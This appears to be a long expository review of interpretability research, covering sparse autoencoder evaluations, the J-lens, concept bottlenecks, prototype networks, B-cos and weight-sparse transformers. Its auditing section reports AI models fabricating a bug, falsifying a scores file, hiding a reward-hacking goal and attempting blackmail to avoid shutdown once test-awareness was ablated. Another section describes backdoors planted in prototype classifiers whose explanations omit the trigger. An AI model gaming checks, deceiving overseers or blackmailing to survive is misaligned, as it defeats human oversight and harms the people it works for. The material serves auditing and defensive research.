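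The true features in real activations are unknown. Korznikov and colleagues reasoned that if the usual tests detect real features, a fully trained SAE should easily beat a partly random one. They therefore trained three restricted versions: one with random dictionary entries that never changed, one whose entries had to stay close to their random starting directions, and one with random encoder weights, so that training could adjust only the dictionary and the activation thresholds. The table shows their results for one type of SAE at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

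| Test | Fully trained | Entries near random | Entries random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing picks the single entry that best tracks a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well a probe can classify texts from that entry alone. Causal editing replaces part of the code for "Paris" with the code for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving other facts. On interpretability, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the best handicapped one scored 0.87.

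Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the handicapped SAEs "match" the trained ones. Their headline figures use the best handicapped version for each test, and no single version did well on all the tests. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Three training runs for each could be too few to detect real differences in some of the other comparisons.

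The interpretability result is also weaker than it looks. The score depends on when an entry is active, which the encoder determines, and the version that came close to 0.90 had a fully trained encoder. The version with a random encoder is the fairer comparison, and only about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7.

The "near random" entries were not very random either. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. An entry could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so an entry could still learn a good deal about a feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an entry has practically no chance of lining up with an arbitrary feature under this limit, but it can be useful without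 lining up. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which caps the similarity at about 0.3, the causal editing score fell only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.68, so their concern about the metric still holds.

Another weakness of causal editing is that an edit that changes nothing still scores about 0.5, because it fails completely to change the intended fact but leaves all other facts alone. Every SAE, trained or handicapped, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 at the later layer of Gemma and in Llama, so their similar scores there show only that none of them edited much.

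But the main conclusion about the metrics stands. A score of 0.69 on sparse probing is weak evidence of a learned concept, because random entries can reach it. With 73,728 entries to choose from, some will track any given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train the three handicapped versions beside it and report the gap on each test. They present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs. The results don't show which entries in a trained dictionary correspond to features that the network uses.

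### Different runs and simpler rivals

A 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on the same data learned different features when they started from different random weights. This differs from explanatory multiplicity, where the explanations differ because the models do, since here there is only one model. If an SAE really listed a network's features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should produce the same list. Because they don't, a concept's absence from one dictionary is poor evidence that the network lacks it.

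Other work they cite found interpretable entries in SAEs trained on networks with random weights. These networks were transformers, the type behind most language models, and had learned nothing, so some of the patterns that earn good labels must come from the text itself.

SAEs have also done poorly on practical tasks. In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported negative results on such tasks and said it was giving SAE research lower priority. Feldhus and Kopf summarise the finding by saying that SAEs did worse than linear probes. Another group found that simple methods steered language models better than SAEs did.

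These comparisons favour the probe in one respect, because someone has already chosen the concept and labelled examples of it. A company that wants to detect harmful requests can do both. The case for SAEs is strongest when nobody knows what to look for, since a good entry then only has to suggest a hypothesis that someone can test in another way.

### From concepts to circuits

Knowing which concepts are present doesn't explain how a network gets from one to the next. *Circuit tracing* looks for the components that carry out a particular task and works out what each passes to the others. In a well-known case, Wang and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They found groups of attention heads (the components that move information between words) and described each group's role by hand. Feldhus and Kopf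 describe later work by Marks and colleagues that builds circuits from SAE entries, including ones involved in gender bias.

Researchers can test such a circuit by removing or changing a component and checking whether the effect matches what the diagram predicts, which is a stricter test than whether a label is plausible. But describing an arbitrary circuit automatically is still an open problem, according to Feldhus and Kopf, and tracing one by hand takes a lot of work. The failures that Korznikov and colleagues found don't carry over to all of this research, because some of it uses transcoders, which they didn't test. Transcoders are relatives of the SAE that imitate what a layer does instead of copying its activations.

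### Words the model could say

Gurnee and colleagues avoid the labelling problem by starting from words. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a method for finding which words an activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

1. Run the model on 1,000 ordinary texts.
2. At a chosen layer, calculate how a small change in the activations would change the final layer's activations at the same position and every later one.
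3. Average these effects over positions and texts. The result is a matrix J.
4. To read a new activation h, multiply it by J and apply the model's own readout, which gives every word or word fragment in the vocabulary a score.

The averaging removes effects that depend on one context and leaves a direction for each word. The highest-scoring words are used to describe the activation. An older method, the logit lens, applies the readout to h directly, which works reasonably well near the end of the network but worse at earlier layers.

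The directions often correspond to steps that the model never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. To test whether the "spider" direction simply contained some "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. That took effect only at later layers, which suggests that the model works out the animal before the number of legs.

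The researchers also tested whether the part of the representation found by the lens is special or just one among many. They built directions for the hidden concepts without using the lens, then split each into a piece made of up to 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens piece usually carried only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the matching J-lens directions fixed. This is much better evidence that the network uses the J-lens piece than a probe or a reconstruction score could give.

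The lens also misses a lot. It has directions only for single words or fragments, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. In another experiment, the model continued a text and broke each line at about the right width, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked the model for the number of characters, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. The model could therefore use information about width without passing it through the part of the network that the lens reads.

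### Auditing a finished model

A lens that shows a model's unspoken steps could help show whether the model is unsafe before people use it. Gurnee and colleagues applied theirs to cases from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to insert a fabricated one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" before the model wrote anything about deception. In another, the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

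Researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where a model with access to company email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model's written reasoning identified the scenario as a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers ablated directions for words such as "fictional" and "simulation", it recognised the test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in the large majority of runs, often on ethical grounds. An audit of only the original outputs would have found no blackmail.

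The lens also worked on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit an automatic grader's biases and hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top words even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?", while the logit lens showed neither word. They never appeared among the lens's top words for a comparison model without the hidden goal.

An auditor still has to interpret the words, because the same word can accompany dishonesty or good judgement. "Fake" appeared when Opus 4.6 invented a bug, when Sonnet 4.5 read the staged emails, and when Opus 4.5 correctly rejected fabricated search results. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fraud" and "secretly" appeared on ordinary coding requests. These words had already appeared when the model had only trained on documents about such cheating and had not yet practised it, so they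 may partly reflect what it had read rather than what it was disposed to do.

A reading that shows nothing harmful is even weaker evidence, because Gurnee and colleagues concede that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the lens, as the line breaks did. Most of their evidence also comes from Anthropic's own models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. People can apply the method to open models, and *J-Space*, a blog post on Hugging Face, describes an attempt to reproduce a small example on one, but that is much less than repeating the audits.

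### Structure that nobody asked for

Some concepts can be read from a network's activations even though nobody trained it to make them readable. The clearest sign is that different parts of the network can use the same direction for a concept. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "France" direction for the "China" direction in the activations on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the right one for China. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. A shared format helps a network answer many questions about the same thing, which may be why ordinary training produces it.

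Judged by Madsen and colleagues' five conditions for inherent interpretability, the J-lens directions do fairly well on nativeness, since swaps show that they take part in computing some outputs. They do worse on agreement, because nobody can predict how far a given swap will move an output, and many swaps fail. They do worst on coverage, because the J-lens part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and the model can do much of its work without it. Ablating the ten strongest directions at each position cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero at the heaviest setting, but hardly reduced performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

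Training can also change which concepts can be read from a network's activations. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. They gave both versions a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain was gone. Partway through the message, the lens showed "pain" and "now" in the earlier model, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the assistant.

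The researchers then tried to change the part that the lens can read. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect on what it should do, and trained it only on written reflections based on ethical principles. Its behaviour improved on uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Ablating the directions for those words largely reversed the improvement. The lens is still an add-on, but the training is a retrofit because it changed the model's weights, and the new behaviour depended on concepts that the lens could read.

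## Image classifiers built to show their reasons

Tools that read concepts from a finished network can't ensure that the network uses those concepts. Engineers can instead build an image classifier whose predictions must pass through parts people can inspect, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. Those parts may be named concepts, patches of training images, or pixel weights that the network computes separately for each image.

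### Predicting through named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues split a classifier into two networks. The first, g, maps the image x to k concept scores, and the second, smaller network, f, maps those scores to a label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). To convert an ordinary network, they resize one layer to k neurons and train each neuron to match one concept. Every training image therefore needs both a label y and a list of concept values c.

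Training uses two losses. The label loss L_Y(f(g(x)), y) measures the error in the final answer, and the concept loss Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) adds up the errors on the individual concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- Independent training fits g to the concepts, and separately fits f to predict labels from the true concept values.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to predict labels from g's outputs.
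- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y + λ Σⱼ L_C, where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

They tried all three on two tasks. One was to grade knee x-rays for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists use for this, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify which of 200 bird species a photograph showed, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The knee column gives the root mean square error. Lower is better in both columns.

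| Model | Error in knee grade | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. The x-rays are a favourable case, because radiologists use those same ten concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points. Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the bird attributes as a side task, without forcing its answer through them, and it misclassified only 16.2% of the images. The attribute labels were therefore useful for recognising birds, and accuracy fell because the bottleneck network had to rely on them alone.

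In return, a person can correct the model. Suppose f classifies a case as severe when 2 × (narrowing) + 3 × (bone spur) − 3 is above zero. For one x-ray, g gives narrowing a score of 0.9 and bone spur a score of 0.8, so the total is 1.8 + 2.4 − 3 = 1.2 and the model predicts severe arthritis. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0. The total falls to −1.2, and the prediction changes to "not severe".

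Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird classifier needed several corrections for a large gain. The simulation assumed the person made no mistakes. Correcting one concept also leaves related ones unchanged, even if black wings and black tails usually go together. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a later design by Vandenhirtz and colleagues that models these correlations.

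The design guarantees that the image affects the label only through the k scores. If someone changes a score, f determines exactly how the prediction changes, but changing the same feature in a real knee may not affect the disease that way. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help to predict arthritis without causing it, so a treatment that removed the swelling might leave the arthritis unchanged. The design also can't guarantee that a score measures only what its name suggests.

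### What else a concept score can carry

*Concept leakage* occurs when a concept score carries information beyond whether the named concept is present. This can happen because the score is a number rather than a yes or no. Suppose two species both have black wings and share every other listed attribute. A joint model could give "black wings" a score of 2 for one species and 3 for the other. Both scores count as a confident yes, but f can use the difference to distinguish the species.

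The training objective barely penalizes this. Under the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, the loss is 0.127 for a score of 2 and 0.049 for a score of 3. Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the birds, so using the lower score adds less than 0.001 to the total loss, while confusing the two species would add far more. The joint model's advantage over the other two bottlenecks may therefore come partly from leakage, though their results don't show how much.

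Koh and colleagues found a clearer sign of trouble in a knee model trained with the same small λ. Its error rose slightly when they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones, so the scores had evidently come to represent something other than the concepts. Independent training offers some protection because f trains only on true concept values and cannot learn a hidden code. It gave the lowest error on the knees when all ten concepts were replaced, although it did slightly worse than the other versions with no corrections.

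The labels can be a problem too. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the bird attributes by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they marked every crow as having black wings. A network could then get "black wings" right by recognising crows from their beaks, even in a photograph that hides the wings. So although the bottleneck models got only about 3% of attributes wrong, this doesn't show that they detect wings.

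*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept scores back to the input and concluded that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in it. The paper relied on post-hoc methods, which can mislead, so it provides weaker evidence than a test that changes the wings in an image and records the concept score.

In one experiment by Koh and colleagues, concept training reduced errors when the backgrounds of bird photos changed. They pasted each bird onto a new background, using one type of scene per species during training, and shuffled the scenes for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test images, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Species that share an attribute appeared in front of different scenes, so the background was a poorer guide to the attribute than to the species. The remaining errors suggest that the concept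 scores still depended partly on the background.

### Comparing an image with training patches

A prototype network doesn't need concept labels. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, and Rudin was among its designers. It compares parts of an image with *prototypes*, each of which represents a patch from a training photograph. The version for 200 bird species has ten prototypes per species, and it classifies a photograph in four steps:

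1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a list of a few hundred numbers.
2. For every cell and every prototype, the model computes the distance d between their lists and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.
3. Each prototype keeps only its highest similarity to any cell.
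4. The model multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, the photograph shows a red-bellied woodpecker. The best-matching prototype for that species has a similarity of 6.499 and a weight of 1.180, which multiplied together contribute 7.669 points. The next two prototypes contribute 4.950 and 4.310, and the total for the species is 32.736. The red-cockaded woodpecker totals only 16.886, and its best prototype contributes 2.565.

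Training first minimises the classification loss plus two extra terms. One pulls at least one cell of each image towards a prototype of the correct species, and the other pushes cells away from the prototypes of other species. A projection step then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species. Finally, training refits the weights that turn similarities into scores. Chen and colleagues prove that if the prototypes don't move far, the projection can lower the correct species' score only by a limited amount.

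"This Looks Like That", the paper that introduced ProtoPNet, describes the model's accuracy as comparable to that of the same networks without prototypes. In later tests on bird images by Jia and colleagues, ProtoPNet scored 84.0% with the standard network ResNet-50, against 85.1% for the plain version. With an older network, VGG16, it scored 79.0% against 76.5%. The best opaque classifier in their comparison reached 89.2%.

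ProtoPNet's design guarantees that each species' score is exactly the sum of the displayed contributions, and that each prototype is the representation of a real training patch. It doesn't guarantee that patches with similar representations are alike in ways a person would recognise. The boxes drawn on the photograph can also mislead, because the numbers in a grid cell depend partly on the surrounding parts of the image.

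### Recognising birds by their resemblance to cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested that hope by replacing the bird prototypes with parts of cars. They used ProtoViT, which combines prototypes with vision transformers, a newer type of image network. They first trained it on the 200 bird species in the usual way. For each prototype, they then searched a set of car photographs for the patch with the most similar representation and substituted it. They fine-tuned the model for ten epochs (passes through the training data) to adapt it to its new prototypes. They also made the same substitution with birds of other species. The table shows accuracy on the original 200 species, averaged over five runs.

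| Network inside ProtoViT | Original bird prototypes | Birds of other species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

The two larger models lost at most 2.5 points. One of them identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes seemed to match black wings with black car doors, or blue feathers with blue paint.

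Similarities to many car parts can carry enough information about a bird's representation to identify it, just as a person can find a point on a map from its distances to a few landmarks, whatever the landmarks are. The explanations are still arithmetically correct, because the altered model adds up similarities to car parts. But the model shows that a prototype network can be accurate without comparing birds in the way an ornithologist would. With real bird prototypes, the pictures look sensible, so a user may not notice if the network is comparing birds differently.

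Baniecki and Biecek also planted *backdoors*, which make a model change its answer when a small trigger appears in the image. They trained PIP-Net, a prototype network, to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone x-rays as normal or abnormal. They then fine-tuned it to give the wrong answer when an image contained the trigger, while keeping its internal description of the image close to that of the same image without the trigger. In the most successful case, the trigger changed 91% of predictions on skin lesions, and accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. Many explanations showed plausible patches of the image and left out the trigger. Inspecting all the prototypes wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because the photographs that illustrate them contain no triggers.

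Both attacks require access to the model, and the backdoors also require control over its training. The attacks undermine the idea that a model is safe because it displays its prototypes, especially when a hospital gets the model from someone else. They don't show that an honest developer's network will have these faults.

### Prototypes that become copies of one another

Prototypes can also become redundant during ordinary training. Ten prototypes for a sparrow should cover different parts, such as the head, wing and breast, but they often end up representing the same part. Jia and colleagues attribute this to *neural collapse*, the tendency of representations of images in the same class to move towards their average during long training. If every part of every sparrow has nearly the same representation, the best position for every prototype is also nearly the same. They call this a "geometric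 inevitability", which is too strong, because neural collapse describes a limit that practical training may not reach.

Adaptive Manifold Prototypes requires the prototypes for each class to have length 1 and stay at right angles to one another, so they can't become copies, however strong the pressure from the classification loss. The model scores a class by squaring the dot product of each prototype with each cell, keeping the highest value for each prototype, and adding these values up with learned weights. A penalty reduces the weights of unneeded prototypes to exactly zero. Each class starts with ten prototypes, and most bird images end up using three.

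With ResNet-50, the repaired model classified 88.4% of the birds correctly. Without the right-angle rule, accuracy fell to 85.2%, and prototypes stayed on the same body part less consistently from image to image, scoring 65.0 out of 100 instead of 76.8. Fifty people also rated the repaired model's explanations above ProtoPNet's for showing distinct parts and for being concise.

But directions at right angles needn't correspond to different body parts. Suppose a cell's representation is (1, 1). Prototypes along the two axes each give a squared dot product of 1, for a total of 2. If we rotate both prototypes by 45 degrees, one gives 2 and the other gives 0, so the total is still 2. With equal weights, the total therefore gives no basis for choosing between the pairs. Jia and colleagues add penalties that encourage each prototype to respond to a small area and discourage overlap between those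 areas. These penalties make the prototypes more likely to correspond to separate parts, but don't guarantee it.

The repair also loses ProtoPNet's direct link between prototypes and training patches. A ProtoPNet prototype is the representation of a training patch, while the new prototypes are directions that the model learns freely. Jia and colleagues illustrate each one with the training patch that activates it most strongly, an example chosen after training, much like the passages used to label an SAE entry.

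### A network that reduces to a weighted sum of pixels

B-cos networks, which Böhle and colleagues developed, contain neither named concepts nor prototypes. They change the basic operation of each layer. A unit in an ordinary layer multiplies its input x by weights w and adds up the results, w·x. A B-cos unit uses weights ŵ of length 1 and also multiplies the result by a measure of alignment:

output = ŵ·x × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

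Here cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, and B is usually 2. If x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and ŵ = (1, 0), the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 3 × 3/5 = 1.8. If ŵ were (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as x, the output would be 5, the largest possible for an input of that length.

Once x is fixed, the cosine is just a number, so we can treat the unit as a linear one with weights (0.6, 0). A whole layer is then a matrix W₁(x) that depends on the input. The next layer is another such matrix, and multiplying them all together gives a single matrix W(x) with

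f(x) = W(x)x

Each row of W(x) holds the weights for one class, one per pixel value. We can display the row as an image. The products of the weights and pixel values add up exactly to the class score. The network takes both r and 1 − r as inputs for each colour value r, because black pixels would otherwise always contribute zero.

An ordinary network whose layers set negative numbers to zero and have no constant offsets also reduces to a weighted sum for each image, but its weights tend to look like noise. B-cos units produce large outputs only when their weights line up with the input, so training for a high score on the correct class pushes the weights towards patterns in the images. As a result, the displayed rows tend to resemble the object.

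The B-cos design guarantees the exact sum but only encourages the resemblance. We also can't use the sum to predict what would happen if a pixel changed, because W(x) would change with it. In the example with ŵ = (1, 0), the second input contributes 0 to the output of 1.8. But if we set that input to zero, x becomes (3, 0), which aligns perfectly with the weights, and the output rises to 3. SHAP and integrated gradients have the same problem, though the B-cos sum comes from the network's own calculation and needs no sampling.

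Baniecki and Biecek include B-cos networks among the interpretable designs said to be as accurate as ordinary classifiers. They note that researchers have compared B-cos explanations with post-hoc ones on a standard benchmark, but could not include prototype networks in such tests because of a lack of versions trained on ImageNet, the usual large image collection.

### Correct arithmetic with the wrong label

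None of these designs can guarantee that a person has understood a part correctly. If someone swapped the names "bone spur" and "joint narrowing" in a concept bottleneck, the predictions would stay the same, but any explanation that used either name would be wrong. The calculation doesn't involve the names, so no proof about it can show that they are right.

Barbiero and colleagues treat a concept as a set of descriptions paired with the things they fit. A translation between a model's term and a person's is *sound* if both terms fit the same things. "Red" translates soundly into the Latin "rubrum", but not into "unum" ("one"), because many red things aren't the number one. Yet if the only red thing in the test data were a red numeral 1, both translations would appear sound. The bird attributes have the same weakness. After the majority vote, a network that detects crows and one that detects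 black wings can agree on every crow.

Each concept score in a concept bottleneck has a name, so we can test whether the score measures what it is named for. For wing colour, we can collect photographs in which the colour varies within a species and check whether the score changes with it. A prototype comes with a picture but no name, so the user has to interpret it. An orange patch might match because of its colour, its texture or the shape of a beak, and people tend to notice whichever explanation they expect. Recolouring the bird while keeping its shape would help to distinguish these explanations.

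Baniecki and Biecek consider concept bottlenecks the better choice when security matters, because a backdoor might show up as an obviously wrong concept. They had no experiments to support this and knew of no work on backdoors in these models. Leakage gives some reason to doubt their claim, because a trigger could change the label by shifting many concept scores slightly while every concept still appeared correct.

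### Converting a trained network

All three designs normally require a specially trained classifier, and the original concept bottleneck also requires concept labels for every training image. Retrofits are meant to avoid most of this work.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues developed the *post-hoc concept bottleneck*, which keeps the trained encoder and replaces the readout. For each concept, such as stripes, they find a direction in the representation, for instance with a linear probe. The strength of the representation along that direction is the concept's score, and a new linear readout predicts the label from the scores. The method adds relatively few weights and leaves the encoder's unchanged. With a ResNet-50 encoder, which has over 20 million weights and a representation of 2,048 numbers, 112 concepts and 200 species would require about 250,000 new weights (2,048 × 112 + 112 × 200).

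The accuracy depends on what the encoder learned. Koh and colleagues measured how well linear probes could find their concepts in an ordinary network. The probes got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, against 3% for the trained bottlenecks, and their error on the knee concepts was 0.68, against 0.53. An encoder trained on a larger and more varied collection of images may do better. If the concept list leaves out something the label depends on, accuracy falls further. Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a second version that recovers much of the loss by adding a correction computed directly from the full representation. But that correction bypasses the bottleneck, and Koh and colleagues warn that changing a concept may not have its full effect when such a side channel is present, because the side channel may carry the same concept.

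Other researchers have greatly reduced the need for concept labels. Baniecki and Biecek credit Oikarinen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues with generating and filtering lists of concepts automatically, which made bottlenecks practical for ImageNet. However, this leaves fewer human judgements to check the concept names against.

*B-cosification*, by Arya and colleagues (2024), changes the encoder as well. When B is 1, the alignment factor disappears and a B-cos unit is almost an ordinary linear one, so Arya and colleagues can rewrite a trained network in B-cos form with hardly any change in its behaviour. They then raise B to 2, remove the constant offsets, and fine-tune the network until it recovers its accuracy. They report that the converted networks' explanations are about as good as those of B-cos networks trained from scratch, and that the converted networks often classify better,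 with a fraction of the training. Interpretability is then built into the network, since the new weights produce both the prediction and its explanation.

An explanatory part can also be trained alongside a classifier and still be an add-on. In *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2021) train a classifier f together with an interpreter g. The interpreter turns the outputs of f's hidden layers into a small set of learned attributes and is trained to reproduce f's output from them. Joint training can make f easier to describe, but f still makes the prediction, and deleting g after training wouldn't change it. When f and g disagree, Parekh and colleagues suggest treating f's prediction with less confidence.

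## Language models trained with few connections

Concept bottlenecks, ProtoPNet and B-cos networks all prescribe the kind of part a prediction must pass through. Researchers have tried a looser approach on language models. It lets training determine the parts and only makes superposition, the packing of several features into the same neurons, harder. This approach tackles superposition during training, whereas a sparse autoencoder tries to undo it afterwards.

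In an ordinary, or *dense*, network almost every weight is non-zero, so a neuron can take input from thousands of others. This makes overlapping features easy to read, even though they require more weights. When the arrows for rock, paper and scissors lie in a plane, reading all three signs takes five non-zero weights, because rock and paper each depend on both coordinates and scissors depends on one. If each sign had its own dimension, three weights would be enough. A network with few non-zero weights and many dimensions therefore does better to give each feature its own dimension.

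### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. The layers pass information through a *residual stream*, a list of numbers, called channels, for each position in the text. Each layer reads some of these channels and adds its results back. Most of the models had 2,048 channels.

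After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept every weight at the start, then kept fewer over roughly the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about 1 non-zero weight in 1,000. A weight set to zero could become non-zero again if a later update made it large enough. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be non-zero. They added an ordinary table of which token (a word or word fragment) tends to follow which, so that the few remaining weights didn't need to store this information.

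Among models with the same number of connections (non-zero weights), wider ones predicted code better and were easier to interpret. Reducing the number of connections without changing the width made models easier to interpret but worse at prediction.

### Pruning a model down to one task

To measure how tangled a model was, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. In one, the model must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit* that could do it. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

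They found the circuits by pruning. Each node gets an on-off switch, and an optimiser adjusts the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node left on. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training data. The researchers usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which is the loss of a model that always gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

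The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Python programmers can open a string with a single or a double quotation mark but must close it with the same one. The model does this in three steps:

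1. An early layer combines the channels for the two marks into two neurons. A "quote detector" is positive for either mark, and a "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head finds the opening mark. It multiplies a constant by the detector's value at each position and turns the products into shares that add up to 1.
3. The head uses these shares to average the classifier's values, and the result raises the score of the matching mark.

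Suppose the constant is 1, and the detector reads 5 at an opening single mark and 0 at the nine tokens that follow. The shares are proportional to e⁵ (about 148) for the mark and 1 for each other token, so the mark gets 148/157, or 94%. If the classifier reads −1 at the mark and 0 elsewhere, the head's output is −0.94, which favours a single mark.

The four main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance.

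### Predicting a failure on long lists

In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, weighting every token equally. A later head favours two brackets if this average exceeds a threshold.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the average falls as the text gets longer. If the threshold is 0.15, a nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. With the same two brackets in 40 tokens, the average is 0.05 and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete, unpruned model. They could also make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before it.

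This is better evidence than the size of the circuit, because it comes from inputs that were not used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. They may compute a similar average, although two models can share a weakness for different reasons.

The bracket circuit was much harder to isolate than the quotation circuit. The researchers removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The six channels in their explanation have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. They could only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. They chose these three circuits because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each.

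### Circuits that pruning creates

Pruning can also produce a circuit that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on children's stories and mostly reproduced the finding that they have smaller circuits than dense ones. He then pruned a model for the nonsensical task of continuing "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes, so the method distinguishes the two tasks, but 30 nodes is still few for a rule that the model had no reason to learn.

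In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "him" or "her". The pronoun should match the first name. But in all the examples used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of them found only this second rule, which fails when both people have the same gender. The complete model was right 81% of the time on such sentences, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

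Some nodes even changed meaning. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. This may be partly because these models rescale their activations before the final readout. Removing most of the nodes shrinks the activations, so the rescaling magnifies the rest. When Drori fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger.

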